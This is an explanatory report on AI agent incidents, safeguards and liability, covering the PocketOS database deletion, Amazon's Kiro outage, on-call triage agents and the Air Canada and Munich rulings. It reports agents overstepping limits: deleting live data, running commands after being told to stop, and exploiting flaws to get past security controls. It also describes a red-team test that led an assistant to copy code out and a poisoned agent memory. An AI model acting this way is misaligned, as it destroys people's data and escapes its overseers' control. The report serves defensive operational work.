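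Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can do. In the case InfoQ describes, attackers copied access keys from a three-person agency whose Amazon bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 in charges in a day. The agency's chatbot needed only one cheap model, but the keys worked for all of them. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant to copy confidential code to an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination but hadn't restricted the assistant to the company's own account.

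### Deletions that can be undone

Railway already had the safeguard that would have made the PocketOS deletion harmless. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the customer could cancel. But the older programming interface that the agent used erased the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface, and now delays deleting backups too.

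This is the strongest safeguard for a case like PocketOS, because it works even when nobody knows which tokens have been left accessible or what an agent might do with them. It has to cover every way a program can delete something, and somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Crane noticed immediately, but 48 hours would probably have been too short if the agent had deleted records that the company uses once a month, so the owner should also get a message whenever a deletion is pending.

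Backups protect against deletions that nobody notices in time, if the agent can't reach them. PocketOS had a copy elsewhere, but it was three months old. A nightly copy to a different supplier, made with a token not stored on any computer the agent uses, would have limited the loss to a day's bookings. The company should also practise restoring the copy, so that customers don't have to wait long. The Guardian reports that restoring the old one took more than two days.

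TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes another case in which a hosting company restored deleted data. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. The agent was trying to remove duplicates that it had created by mistake, on infrastructure that a new website shared with the live course system. Amazon, the hosting company, restored the data.

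### Confirmation by a person

Crane also wants hosting companies to require confirmation before destructive actions, for example by text message or email. This only helps if the agent can't give the confirmation itself. If Railway had asked for the word DELETE in the same request, the agent could have supplied it, and an agent that can read the owner's inbox could confirm by email. A prompt on the owner's phone would help as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

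The message also has to make clear to the owner what will happen. "Delete the live database with all current reservations?" is harder to approve by mistake than "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?", especially for somebody who thinks the agent is working on a test copy. Railway's staged changes feature similarly lists all pending changes for review before any of them takes effect.

People who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests. Irreversible actions are rare enough that an agent could ask for confirmation only before those. At the 0.8% share that Anthropic measured, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would ask about eight times.

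### Switching an agent off

An off-switch is useful when damage builds up over minutes or hours. Switching off the accounting agent after ten minutes would have saved the company more than 80% of the $50,000, but a switch would not have reduced the damage at PocketOS.

A message telling an agent to stop may not stop it, because the message is just more text for the model to process. Crane mentions a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* recounts that in February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She couldn't stop it from her phone. Security Boulevard's *Meta’s AI Safety Chief Couldn’t Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) concludes that every agent in production needs a remote switch that overrides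 any task in progress.

Such a switch can work in two places. The scaffold can check for a stop signal before every model call and tool call, and stop if the signal is set. The operator can also cancel the agent's credentials, so that other systems reject its requests even if part of the agent is still running. The agent needs its own credentials for this, because cancelling a token it shared with the payment system, for example, would also stop payments.

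A sudden stop can leave work half done, such as a refund that the agent has paid but not recorded. Databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and the scaffold can finish or undo the current group before it halts. This is often impossible when the steps run in different companies' systems, so staff have to read the trace to see how far the agent got. Operators should therefore test the off-switch while the agent is busy. Legal rules for automated share trading require an off-switch.

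### What it costs to halt

Nobody was waiting for either agent in these incidents. If Cursor's agent had stopped at the credential problem, Crane would have lost only a few minutes. But stopping the refund agent from the earlier example leaves a customer without an answer, so its limits need more thought.

Suppose the shop's cases normally take about six calls, but one genuine case in 200 takes more than 15. With a limit of 15 calls and 10,000 requests a day, the shop would hand 50 customers a day to staff unnecessarily. A limit of 40 might reduce that to two. At 3p a call, a stuck run would then cost £1.20 instead of 45p, which is a small price for 48 fewer interruptions a day. The shop can set a generous limit on calls because each one does little harm. It should be stricter about payments, where a single call can lose hundreds of pounds.

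Switching off the whole agent creates much more work for staff. The shop gets an average of 417 requests an hour, so at five minutes each it would need 35 people to answer them. A shop that relies on an agent is unlikely to have that many free. The shop could instead switch off only the refund tool and let the agent continue to answer questions, look up orders and collect photographs. Customers would wait longer for refunds but would still get replies. A drive-through can replace its agent more easily, as long as someone on the shift is free to take orders by headset.

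Delays have a similar drawback. Keeping a deleted database for 48 hours only needs some storage from the hosting company, but a 48-hour wait for every £8 refund would annoy thousands of customers. The shop could pay small refunds immediately and hold those above £100 for an hour so that a grader or a member of staff can check them.

### How common such incidents are

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. These cases show that PocketOS was not an isolated incident, but they are almost no help in estimating how often agents do damage, because that also requires knowing how many times agents ran without causing any. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if the 188 cases came from ten million runs, and about one in 53 million if they came from ten billion.

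The number of cases is also uncertain, because most companies have no reason to publicise an expensive mistake. PocketOS became famous because its founder wrote a post that drew more than 6.8 million views, and the accounting loop became public through a security firm's report that didn't name the company. Small losses and mistakes that staff quickly fix probably go unreported far more often. A rising count could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more companies use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

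Cyera sells security products, including one for AI agents, so it benefits if customers think such damage is common. Its cases may be accurate, but this interest is a reason to check how it selected them before relying on the total. Security Boulevard cites a figure from the software company Gravitee that 88% of organisations had confirmed or suspected security incidents with AI agents. The same caution applies to this figure, which also combines confirmed incidents with suspected ones, and a suspicion requires much less evidence.

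Independent incident collections have different weaknesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports. The database relies on submissions, so it misses incidents that nobody reports to it. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. It records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Adding these collections together would count PocketOS more than once.

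These incidents are more useful as test cases. For each one, an operator can work out which of its own limits would have stopped the agent, then check by recreating the incident in a sandbox, with a corrupted record or a production token left in a file. To measure how often its own agent runs into problems, the operator can count how many runs per 10,000 hit a limit and have someone read the traces of those runs. Unlike Cyera's total, this rate is based on a known number of runs, and it includes cases in which a limit prevented the damage.

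## Agents with access to Amazon's production systems

Amazon uses coding agents on its own systems and also sells them to customers, so it has a commercial interest in how people explain an outage that involves one. In February and March 2026 it publicly disputed press reports that linked AI tools to failures at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and in its online shop. Much of the argument was about whether to blame the tool or the person who used it, which affects what a company fixes afterwards.

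### The interruption of Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the following February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, these sources said that engineers had let Kiro make the changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the collection of servers and settings that a service runs on. Deleting a live service's environment takes the service down until the new one is ready, though rebuilding can be a sensible repair on a test copy.

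Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer's role, the set of permissions that a person or program uses in AWS, was misconfigured. The company called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

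The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push a change. This time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions.

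Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in two recent disruptions. One senior employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that the claim of a second event at AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so Amazon was disputing which division it affected.

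### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon described the misconfigured role as "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool", with or without AI. This is correct as far as permissions go, because a role that allows deletion allows it for a person, a script or an agent. Ordinary software can also do more damage than Kiro did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions an earlier, larger AWS outage that Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

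But the role only determines what the tool is able to do. Whether it deletes anything depends on how it works.

| Who or what has the excessive permissions | What has to happen before it deletes a live environment |
|---|---|
| A fixed script | a programmer has written a deletion into it, or a bug produces one |
| An engineer | the engineer decides to delete a live service, or mistakes it for a test copy |
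| An agent | the model selects deletion as a step towards its task |

If engineers with such a role deleted a live environment in one repair job out of 10,000, and an agent did so in one out of 1,000, the same permissions mistake would lead to ten times as many outages with the agent. These numbers are invented, and the true difference could be smaller or even favour the agent. Amazon could find out by counting how often people and agents with similar permissions delete live resources. Without such a count, its claim shows that the fault is possible with any tool, but not that it is equally likely with each.

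"User error" reasonably describes the mistake that was easiest to prevent, which was the engineer's misconfigured role. Correcting that role protects the service against mistakes by agents, scripts and engineers. But "user error" doesn't explain why the agent had an engineer's permissions. If Kiro had had a narrower role of its own, it could not have deleted the environment, even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

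Peer review of access also has a weakness when an agent does the work. A colleague reviewing an engineer's request for access can ask what the engineer plans to do, but nobody can say in advance which steps an agent will choose, so it is safer to review the change itself. AWS shows its customers how to do this with Kiro. The agent writes its repair as a pull request, a proposed code change that others can read, and the system deploys it only after a developer approves it. With this process in place in December, a reviewer would have seen the deletion before it happened.

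### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shop then had four high-severity incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. According to an internal review cited in Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*, nearly 120,000 orders were lost, and Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the primary contributors.

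A much larger outage on 5 March left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the loss at 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as on 2 March. Amazon attributed this outage to a faulty software deployment and says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, the incident with a known link to AI lost far fewer orders than this one.

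The suspicion of a wider problem comes from a briefing note for an internal meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one change had damaged many systems. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the trend's characteristics and also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, asked staff to attend the meeting, which is normally optional.

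Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026). Managers may have wanted to play down an embarrassing cause, or somebody may have checked the draft and found it wrong. We can't tell which from the deletion alone.

The notes also cited causes unrelated to AI. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists corrupted data, bypassed authorisation requirements and weak safeguards in the control plane, the software engineers use to configure other systems. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with a higher number of urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes.

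A rising number of incidents doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Amazon would have to compare how often changes fail with and without AI assistance on similar systems. If half of all changes and half of the failed ones were AI-assisted, AI-assisted changes would be no riskier than others. Outages could still increase, because engineers who work faster make more changes. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant interviewed in *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), worries that faster coding disrupts how companies check and deploy software.

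### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon acknowledges that in one of the incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The version of the statement that Roytburg quoted in March has "an agent" where a later copy has "an AI tool".

In the same statement, Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the AI tool's inaccurate advice. Amazon seems to mean that the important fault was in its systems, which allowed one engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should. That may well be the fault most worth fixing, but the AI tool still contributed to the error. The absence of AI-written code doesn't contradict the leaked note, because a person can make an "AI-assisted" change by hand after asking a model for advice.

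The outdated page could also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but wiki pages often show who last edited them and when, which a model's summary may leave out. A company can have the tool show the date and source of each page it uses, and warn the engineer if nobody has reviewed the page for a year. Somebody also has to keep the pages current. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

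### Did Amazon introduce senior sign-off?

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and it publicly denied introducing new approval rules for engineers using AI tools. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the extra reviews as something Amazon did.

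Amazon does appear to have tightened its rules in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since a rule like this requires more approvals but applies to every change, whether or not AI was involved. Treadwell may also have dropped or changed the plan after writing the note.

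| Point | What both sides accept | What they dispute or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | an interruption in one region, with excessive permissions | whether AI was a cause, and how long it lasted |
| Second incident | it happened somewhere in Amazon | whether it affected AWS |
| Retail outages, March 2026 | several outages, at least one involving an AI tool | whether AI-assisted changes were part of a trend |
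| Senior sign-off | Amazon held a meeting about its outages | whether the reported rule ever took effect |

A rule that covers all changes is also easier to enforce than one that covers only AI-assisted changes. In the wiki incident, an engineer acted on a model's advice, and the resulting change might have looked like any other. Under the narrower rule, a reviewer would have relied on the engineer to mention the advice. Requiring two reviews for every change avoids this problem but slows down harmless changes and urgent repairs.

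### The Kiro team's agent for investigating alarms

Another team at Amazon gives its agent much less power over live systems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the engineers who run Kiro's own service use an agent to investigate alarms. The team runs the systems that carry users' requests to models from several suppliers. A drop in availability could come from too little capacity, a bad release, fraud or a badly set alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

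When an alarm fires, monitoring software opens a ticket. A separate program watches the queue and starts one agent session for each ticket. The agent can read AWS accounts, logs and other records. It posts its findings on the ticket and links each claim to the query behind it. For difficult judgments, the system puts the same question to models from three suppliers and looks for more evidence if they disagree.

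The team has written 107 playbooks, each with instructions for one kind of situation. The agent starts with only an index and opens a playbook when a ticket matches it. If every playbook were in the prompt, the model would have to process instructions for dozens of alarms that had not fired, and a long investigation would fill the context window sooner.

In the main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's answers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis to the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to two possibilities that called for different responses, a production bug or a problem with adding capacity. It had also confirmed that customers were affected and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

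An earlier case shows why such an agent can be useful even to experienced engineers. Errors on a new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated groups of servers. This finding led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system the service depended on. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not during an incident on a weekend night.

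Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. In an investigation with 200 calls, about six would write something, such as a comment on the ticket. Somarouthu writes that such calls "can be gated", meaning the team can require approval for them, but doesn't say which ones the team gates. This agent can only read the AWS accounts, so it could not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment.

Read-only access would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the AI tool only gave advice and an engineer acted on it. The links to the underlying queries help if the engineer opens them, but someone who has seen the agent be right many times may not do so at three in the morning. The team could test this in occasional training exercises by giving engineers a past case with a wrong diagnosis and recording how many notice the error.

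### How the agent learned from the wrong text

The Kiro team's agent also keeps lessons from its work. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. Closed tickets go into a searchable archive. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or an addition to an existing one, and engineers review the draft.

The program that saved lessons used to accept whatever text was waiting when a session ended. If something interrupted the session, that text could be a raw comment from a ticket, which later sessions then treated as a lesson. Somarouthu reports that the team now checks each lesson for the required structure before saving it and removes bad entries every night.

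Read-only access to production didn't protect against this fault because the agent's memory was still writable, and one bad entry could influence every later investigation. For example, a frustrated engineer might write "ignore this alarm, it's always wrong" on a ticket. That could be good advice about one badly set alarm, but if the agent stored it as a general lesson, it could lead the agent to dismiss a real outage weeks later.

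A structural check catches raw comments, but a false lesson in the right format would pass. Operators should therefore be able to see who or what added each lesson, test new lessons against old incidents, and remove a lesson together with anything the agent later derived from it. These are the same precautions engineers take with code changes, and they also protect against someone planting instructions in a ticket.

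Good written instructions seem to matter a great deal for this kind of work. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, published an account by a two-person reliability team at the company STCLab that built a similar agent. The team found that its runbooks, the instructions for handling particular alarms, mattered more than the choice of model. Before the team had the agent, an engineer spent 15 to 20 minutes on the first checks for every alert. The Kiro agent's time of under 14 minutes is not much shorter, although the alarms were different. The main benefit is that an engineer can sleep or do other work while the agent investigates.

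### Should agents respond first?

Boris Tane, who is building a company called Polylane to automate on-call work, wants to go further. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that teams designed on-call work around limited human attention. They set alarms to ignore small problems so that engineers aren't woken for them, and they reduce millions of measurements to a few charts because a person can't read them all. Now that agents write most of the code and production systems change constantly, he says, engineers who investigate every fault by hand limit how fast a company can release software.

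Tane proposes that agents investigate every alarm, fix what they can and page a person only when they encounter something new. Because agents can look into minor signals without taking up engineers' time, the team could monitor far more of them, such as a 3% rise in response times that would never justify waking somebody. Each investigation should end with a pull request containing the repair and the evidence for it, so that the engineer only has to accept or reject it. The same agents should check proposed changes before release for anything that could damage the live system.

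Even if an agent makes it easy to investigate more signals, each false page still interrupts an engineer. Suppose the agent examines 5,000 unusual signals a day, of which five are real problems. If it pages an engineer for all five and for about 1% of the harmless ones, the engineer gets 55 pages a day, or one every 26 minutes. To keep false pages to one a day, the agent could wrongly escalate only about one harmless signal in 5,000. A team that adds thousands of checks therefore needs an extremely accurate agent, or it must hold doubtful cases until morning.

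Tane suggests a two-week trial in which a team gives an agent read-only access, assigns it their noisiest alarm and has it post its conclusion before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer found something the agent had missed. The trial is easy to run and safe, but most alerts from an alarm that everybody ignores are false, so an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would do well. If the alarm fires ten times a day and 1% of the alerts are real, there is about a one in four chance that the two weeks would contain no real incident.

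Engineers who have read the agent's conclusion may also agree with it without checking. A better trial would hide the conclusion, for at least some alarms, until the engineer has written down their own. It should also include past incidents with known causes and count the agent's false claims as well as its omissions.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the following day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents but is concerned about the rare ones they can't. A control system must be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to understand when it fails. Hochstein compares this with the Air France flight 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which were caused partly by unexpected behaviour in complex control systems.

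Tane assumes that an agent will call a person when it reaches its limits. In Hochstein's scenario, the agent instead attempts a repair and makes the problem worse, perhaps several times, before anybody joins. The engineers then have to understand the original fault, the effects of each attempted repair and what the agents are still doing. They may also have to work against agents that keep changing the system during the engineers' own repair.

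Hochstein doesn't expect better models to solve this, because more capable agents may be even harder to predict. Hochstein cites a talk by OpenAI about agents that, while pursuing their goals, used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls. This led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A colleague who did the same would seem unreasonable, so engineers can't assume that agents will behave as they expect colleagues to.

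The scenario is a prediction, and a few accidents in aviation can't show how likely it is in software. The reported events at Cost Explorer resemble its first part, since the agent's attempted repair caused the interruption. They also show how much downtime one failure can cause. If an agent normally repairs a fault 25 minutes sooner than an engineer would, it needs about 31 successful repairs to make up for one 13-hour interruption. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time and caused such an interruption the other 5% would increase total downtime.

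Much of the disagreement depends on what an agent may do without a person's approval. If it can only investigate and propose a repair, as on the Kiro team, Hochstein's scenario is mostly ruled out, but customers must wait for someone to approve the repair. If it can act alone, it can end some outages within minutes but prolong others. Teams can let it take a few easily reversed actions without approval, such as moving traffic away from a faulty server. If its first attempt fails, it should stop and page a person. Once a person takes over, every agent on the incident should lose the ability to make changes.

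Some companies already use agents between these extremes. LaunchDarkly, which makes software for controlling releases, has three agents that take an alert as far as a pull request. One of them reviews the repair plan, and the system notifies the on-call engineer when the proposed change is ready. At Anthropic, Claude responds first when automated builds or tests of code fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, it reads every alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page somebody. In one case, an engineer asked it why about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, and it traced the problem to a setting that somebody had switched on that morning. A mistake in this work can delay programmers or let a bug through, but it doesn't immediately stop customers from buying anything.

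### Agents that watch one component

Agents can also look for problems before an alarm goes off. Anthropic's engineers have assigned separate copies of Claude to individual parts of their system for storing code. Each of these "superfans" has access to logs and measurements and looks for anything strange in its component, while the ordinary alarms stay in place. In *Agentic Monitoring*, Congdon (2026) quotes Anthropic's description and argues that companies will run software this way in future.

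Congdon focuses on releases and configuration changes because, according to a well-known Google estimate, changes cause about 70% of outages. Monitoring each change closely used to take a lot of work. Teams that carefully chose their own measurements usually had safe releases already, so they gained little. Applying the same general measurements to every service produced too many false alarms. An agent can instead read the code, work out what a particular change might break and write checks for it.

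In Congdon's prototype, an agent first writes a monitoring plan, which an ordinary program then runs. If a check fails, an agent investigates and can call a person. This produced clearer signals and used far less model output than having an agent watch the system continuously. The signals were probably clearer because fixed checks, unlike an agent, give the same result every time. Engineers can also read and correct the plan before the release.

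Congdon reports detecting faults in unfamiliar systems more precisely and quickly than would have been possible a year earlier, but gives no figures. The noise reduction and the labelled test examples were important to the prototype's success, so another team may not get the same results by simply connecting a model to its logs. Congdon also accepts that an engineer who knows a system deeply may still find a fault faster.

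Monitoring each component separately can miss problems that involve more than one. In the Kiro team's capacity case, the cause was in a different system from the errors, and finding it required comparing groups of servers. An agent assigned to one component might see only normal behaviour there. Operators therefore still need checks on the whole path of a customer's request, such as a test purchase every minute in an online shop.

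### What teams have measured

Salesforce's *How Agentforce Enabled Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* reports one of the largest improvements, a fall of about 70% to 80% in response time for the company's most common incidents. Agents rank the affected customers by urgency and prepare the repairs, which staff can then start with a single click. Previously, people had to debate the order and start thousands of automated procedures by hand, so part of the improvement could come from a better procedure that ordinary software could also have followed. The figure also measures only speed, so it doesn't show how often a repair addressed the wrong fault and a second one was needed.

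Amazon has studied a more cautious arrangement in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, which covers 232 production incidents over 17 weeks. The agent guides a human operator through the runbook for an incident, evaluates the outcome and suggests edits where the instructions had gaps. Because the runbook records what the agent learns, people can read and correct it, and can still use it if they stop using the agent. The approach could also have helped with the outdated wiki, if somebody had checked the suggested edits.

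The Kiro team has thousands of completed investigations and hundreds of corrections from engineers. These numbers don't give an error rate, because engineers may not correct every mistake and one correction may apply to many investigations. Estimating the error rate would require checking a random sample by hand, as with the refund agent. Here the sample would be drawn from closed tickets whose causes engineers have established.

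Even if an agent rarely misdiagnosed incidents, a team would still know little about the risk of the rare disaster that Hochstein describes. If an agent handled 232 incidents without making any of them seriously worse, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or about one incident in 77. At that rate, a team with 14 incidents a week could expect a serious failure roughly every six weeks. Teams can look for such failures sooner by recreating difficult incidents in a sandbox, including some with misleading logs or a repair that doesn't work, and checking whether the agent stops and calls a person.

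## Who answers for an agent's decisions: Air Canada, the EU and Utah

When an agent's mistake costs somebody money, finding the technical cause doesn't settle who has to pay. Amazon could call the Cost Explorer interruption "user error" and correct a role, but a customer who lost money needs a company or a person to claim it from, because software has no legal personality and no money. Courts have only begun to deal with such claims, while the EU and Utah have assigned some of the duties in advance.

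### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out reductions after travel.

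Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, without explaining why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", though the decision doesn't quote the airline using that phrase. Rivers called the argument remarkable and wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

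Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. It didn't explain why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at such short notice at the full fare.

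The finding of carelessness rests on little evidence, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the answer may have come from a script. A company with test results, regular manual checks of real conversations and a record of prompt corrections could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, its terms for carrying passengers, but never produced the relevant text, so that defence failed too.

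Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (The two full fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers calculated with C$1,630.36, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

The ruling carries little legal authority, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. The tribunal hears certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from documents without a hearing. The damages were small, but an agent can repeat the same mistake with every customer. A thousand claims like Moffatt's would have cost Air Canada about C$650,000 in damages.

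### Google's AI Overviews

A German court held Google responsible for its AI's statements on different legal grounds. LG München I (2026), a judgment of Munich's regional court dated 28 May, concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates above its links. In January, a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The system had connected the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

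German courts normally hold search engines liable for other people's content only after a warning about an obvious violation. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, the court gave three reasons for treating the overviews differently. The overviews used their own words and structure. They contained claims that none of the linked pages made. And the publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages over claims the owners had never made, so Google might have been the only party they could sue.

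Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people are generally liable for a false statement even if others could find out that it is false. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Rivers had answered Air Canada similarly about its bereavement page.

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, and received money. The publishers in the Munich case didn't have to show any fault, but they received only an interim order. It forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Good monitoring might protect a deployer against a claim like Moffatt's, but it would help against an order like the one in Munich only by preventing the false statement or correcting it early.

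The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anybody complained, because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form, which they used. Google asked for more information 22 days after the first email. An operator whose agent talks about other people or companies therefore needs a way for complaints to reach somebody who can correct the answer.

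German law on this is not settled. Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other websites, and that the operator only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, describes the Berlin approach as arguably closer to how AI search works. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the Munich court's theory of liability as unusual. The Berlin reasoning would hardly help a refund agent, though, because the agent tells customers about the shop's own rules and their own orders.

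All these cases concern things that software told people, so they don't settle who bears the loss when an agent pays out money or deletes records. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, on whether a company answers for its AI's prescribing mistakes. She said in June that the courts "have not worked that out", mostly because nobody had asked them to.

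### Dividing a loss by contract

Few shops build every part of an agent themselves. Suppose the refund shop buys its agent from a software vendor, which pays another company for the model. The customer has a contract only with the shop, so if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop still owes the money, whatever it has agreed with the vendor.

The contracts between the companies determine who bears the shop's own losses. They often cap each side's liability, for instance at a year's fees, and may include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If a fault made the agent pay £60,000 to customers who weren't entitled to it, the shop could ask for the money back, but chasing thousands of small payments might cost more than it recovered. The vendor would owe the shop at most £24,000, and the model supplier would owe the vendor at most £5,000.

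| Company | Loses or pays | Recovers | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | £60,000 | £24,000 from the vendor | £36,000 |
| Software vendor | £24,000 | £5,000 from the model supplier | £19,000 |
| Model supplier | £5,000 | nothing | £5,000 |

The shop bears more than half even when both suppliers are at fault. It would bear everything if the cause were an outdated returns policy that the shop had given the agent.

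It is hard to show that a supplier broke its contract when everyone knows that models make mistakes. If the shop bought an agent that normally gets 1% of decisions wrong, one wrong refund is hardly a breach. The contract could instead set a maximum error rate, measured on a random sample of decisions each month. The shop and the supplier would have to agree beforehand on who judges the sample and what counts as wrong.

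The shop also needs evidence of where the fault lay. Its own traces don't show which of the supplier's servers handled a request, and that was the decisive fact when Anthropic misrouted Claude requests in August 2025. The contract can require the supplier to keep records of this, hand them over in a dispute and announce changes to the model.

Some losses have several causes. The PocketOS deletion involved the founder's token, Cursor's agent, Anthropic's model and Railway's hosting system. If Railway had not recovered the database, each of the four companies could have blamed the others, and it isn't clear how a court would have divided the loss. It is also unclear when a company must honour a promise that its agent had no permission to make, and how much checking counts as reasonable care when a company knows its agent's error rate.

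Product liability law covers only some of the harm an agent's decisions can cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so neither a wrong refund nor a company's lost database would qualify.

### What the EU AI Act requires

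The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does little to help a customer recover money. The Munich court found that the Act lets an injured party complain to the supervising authority, but that any other claim depends on national law.

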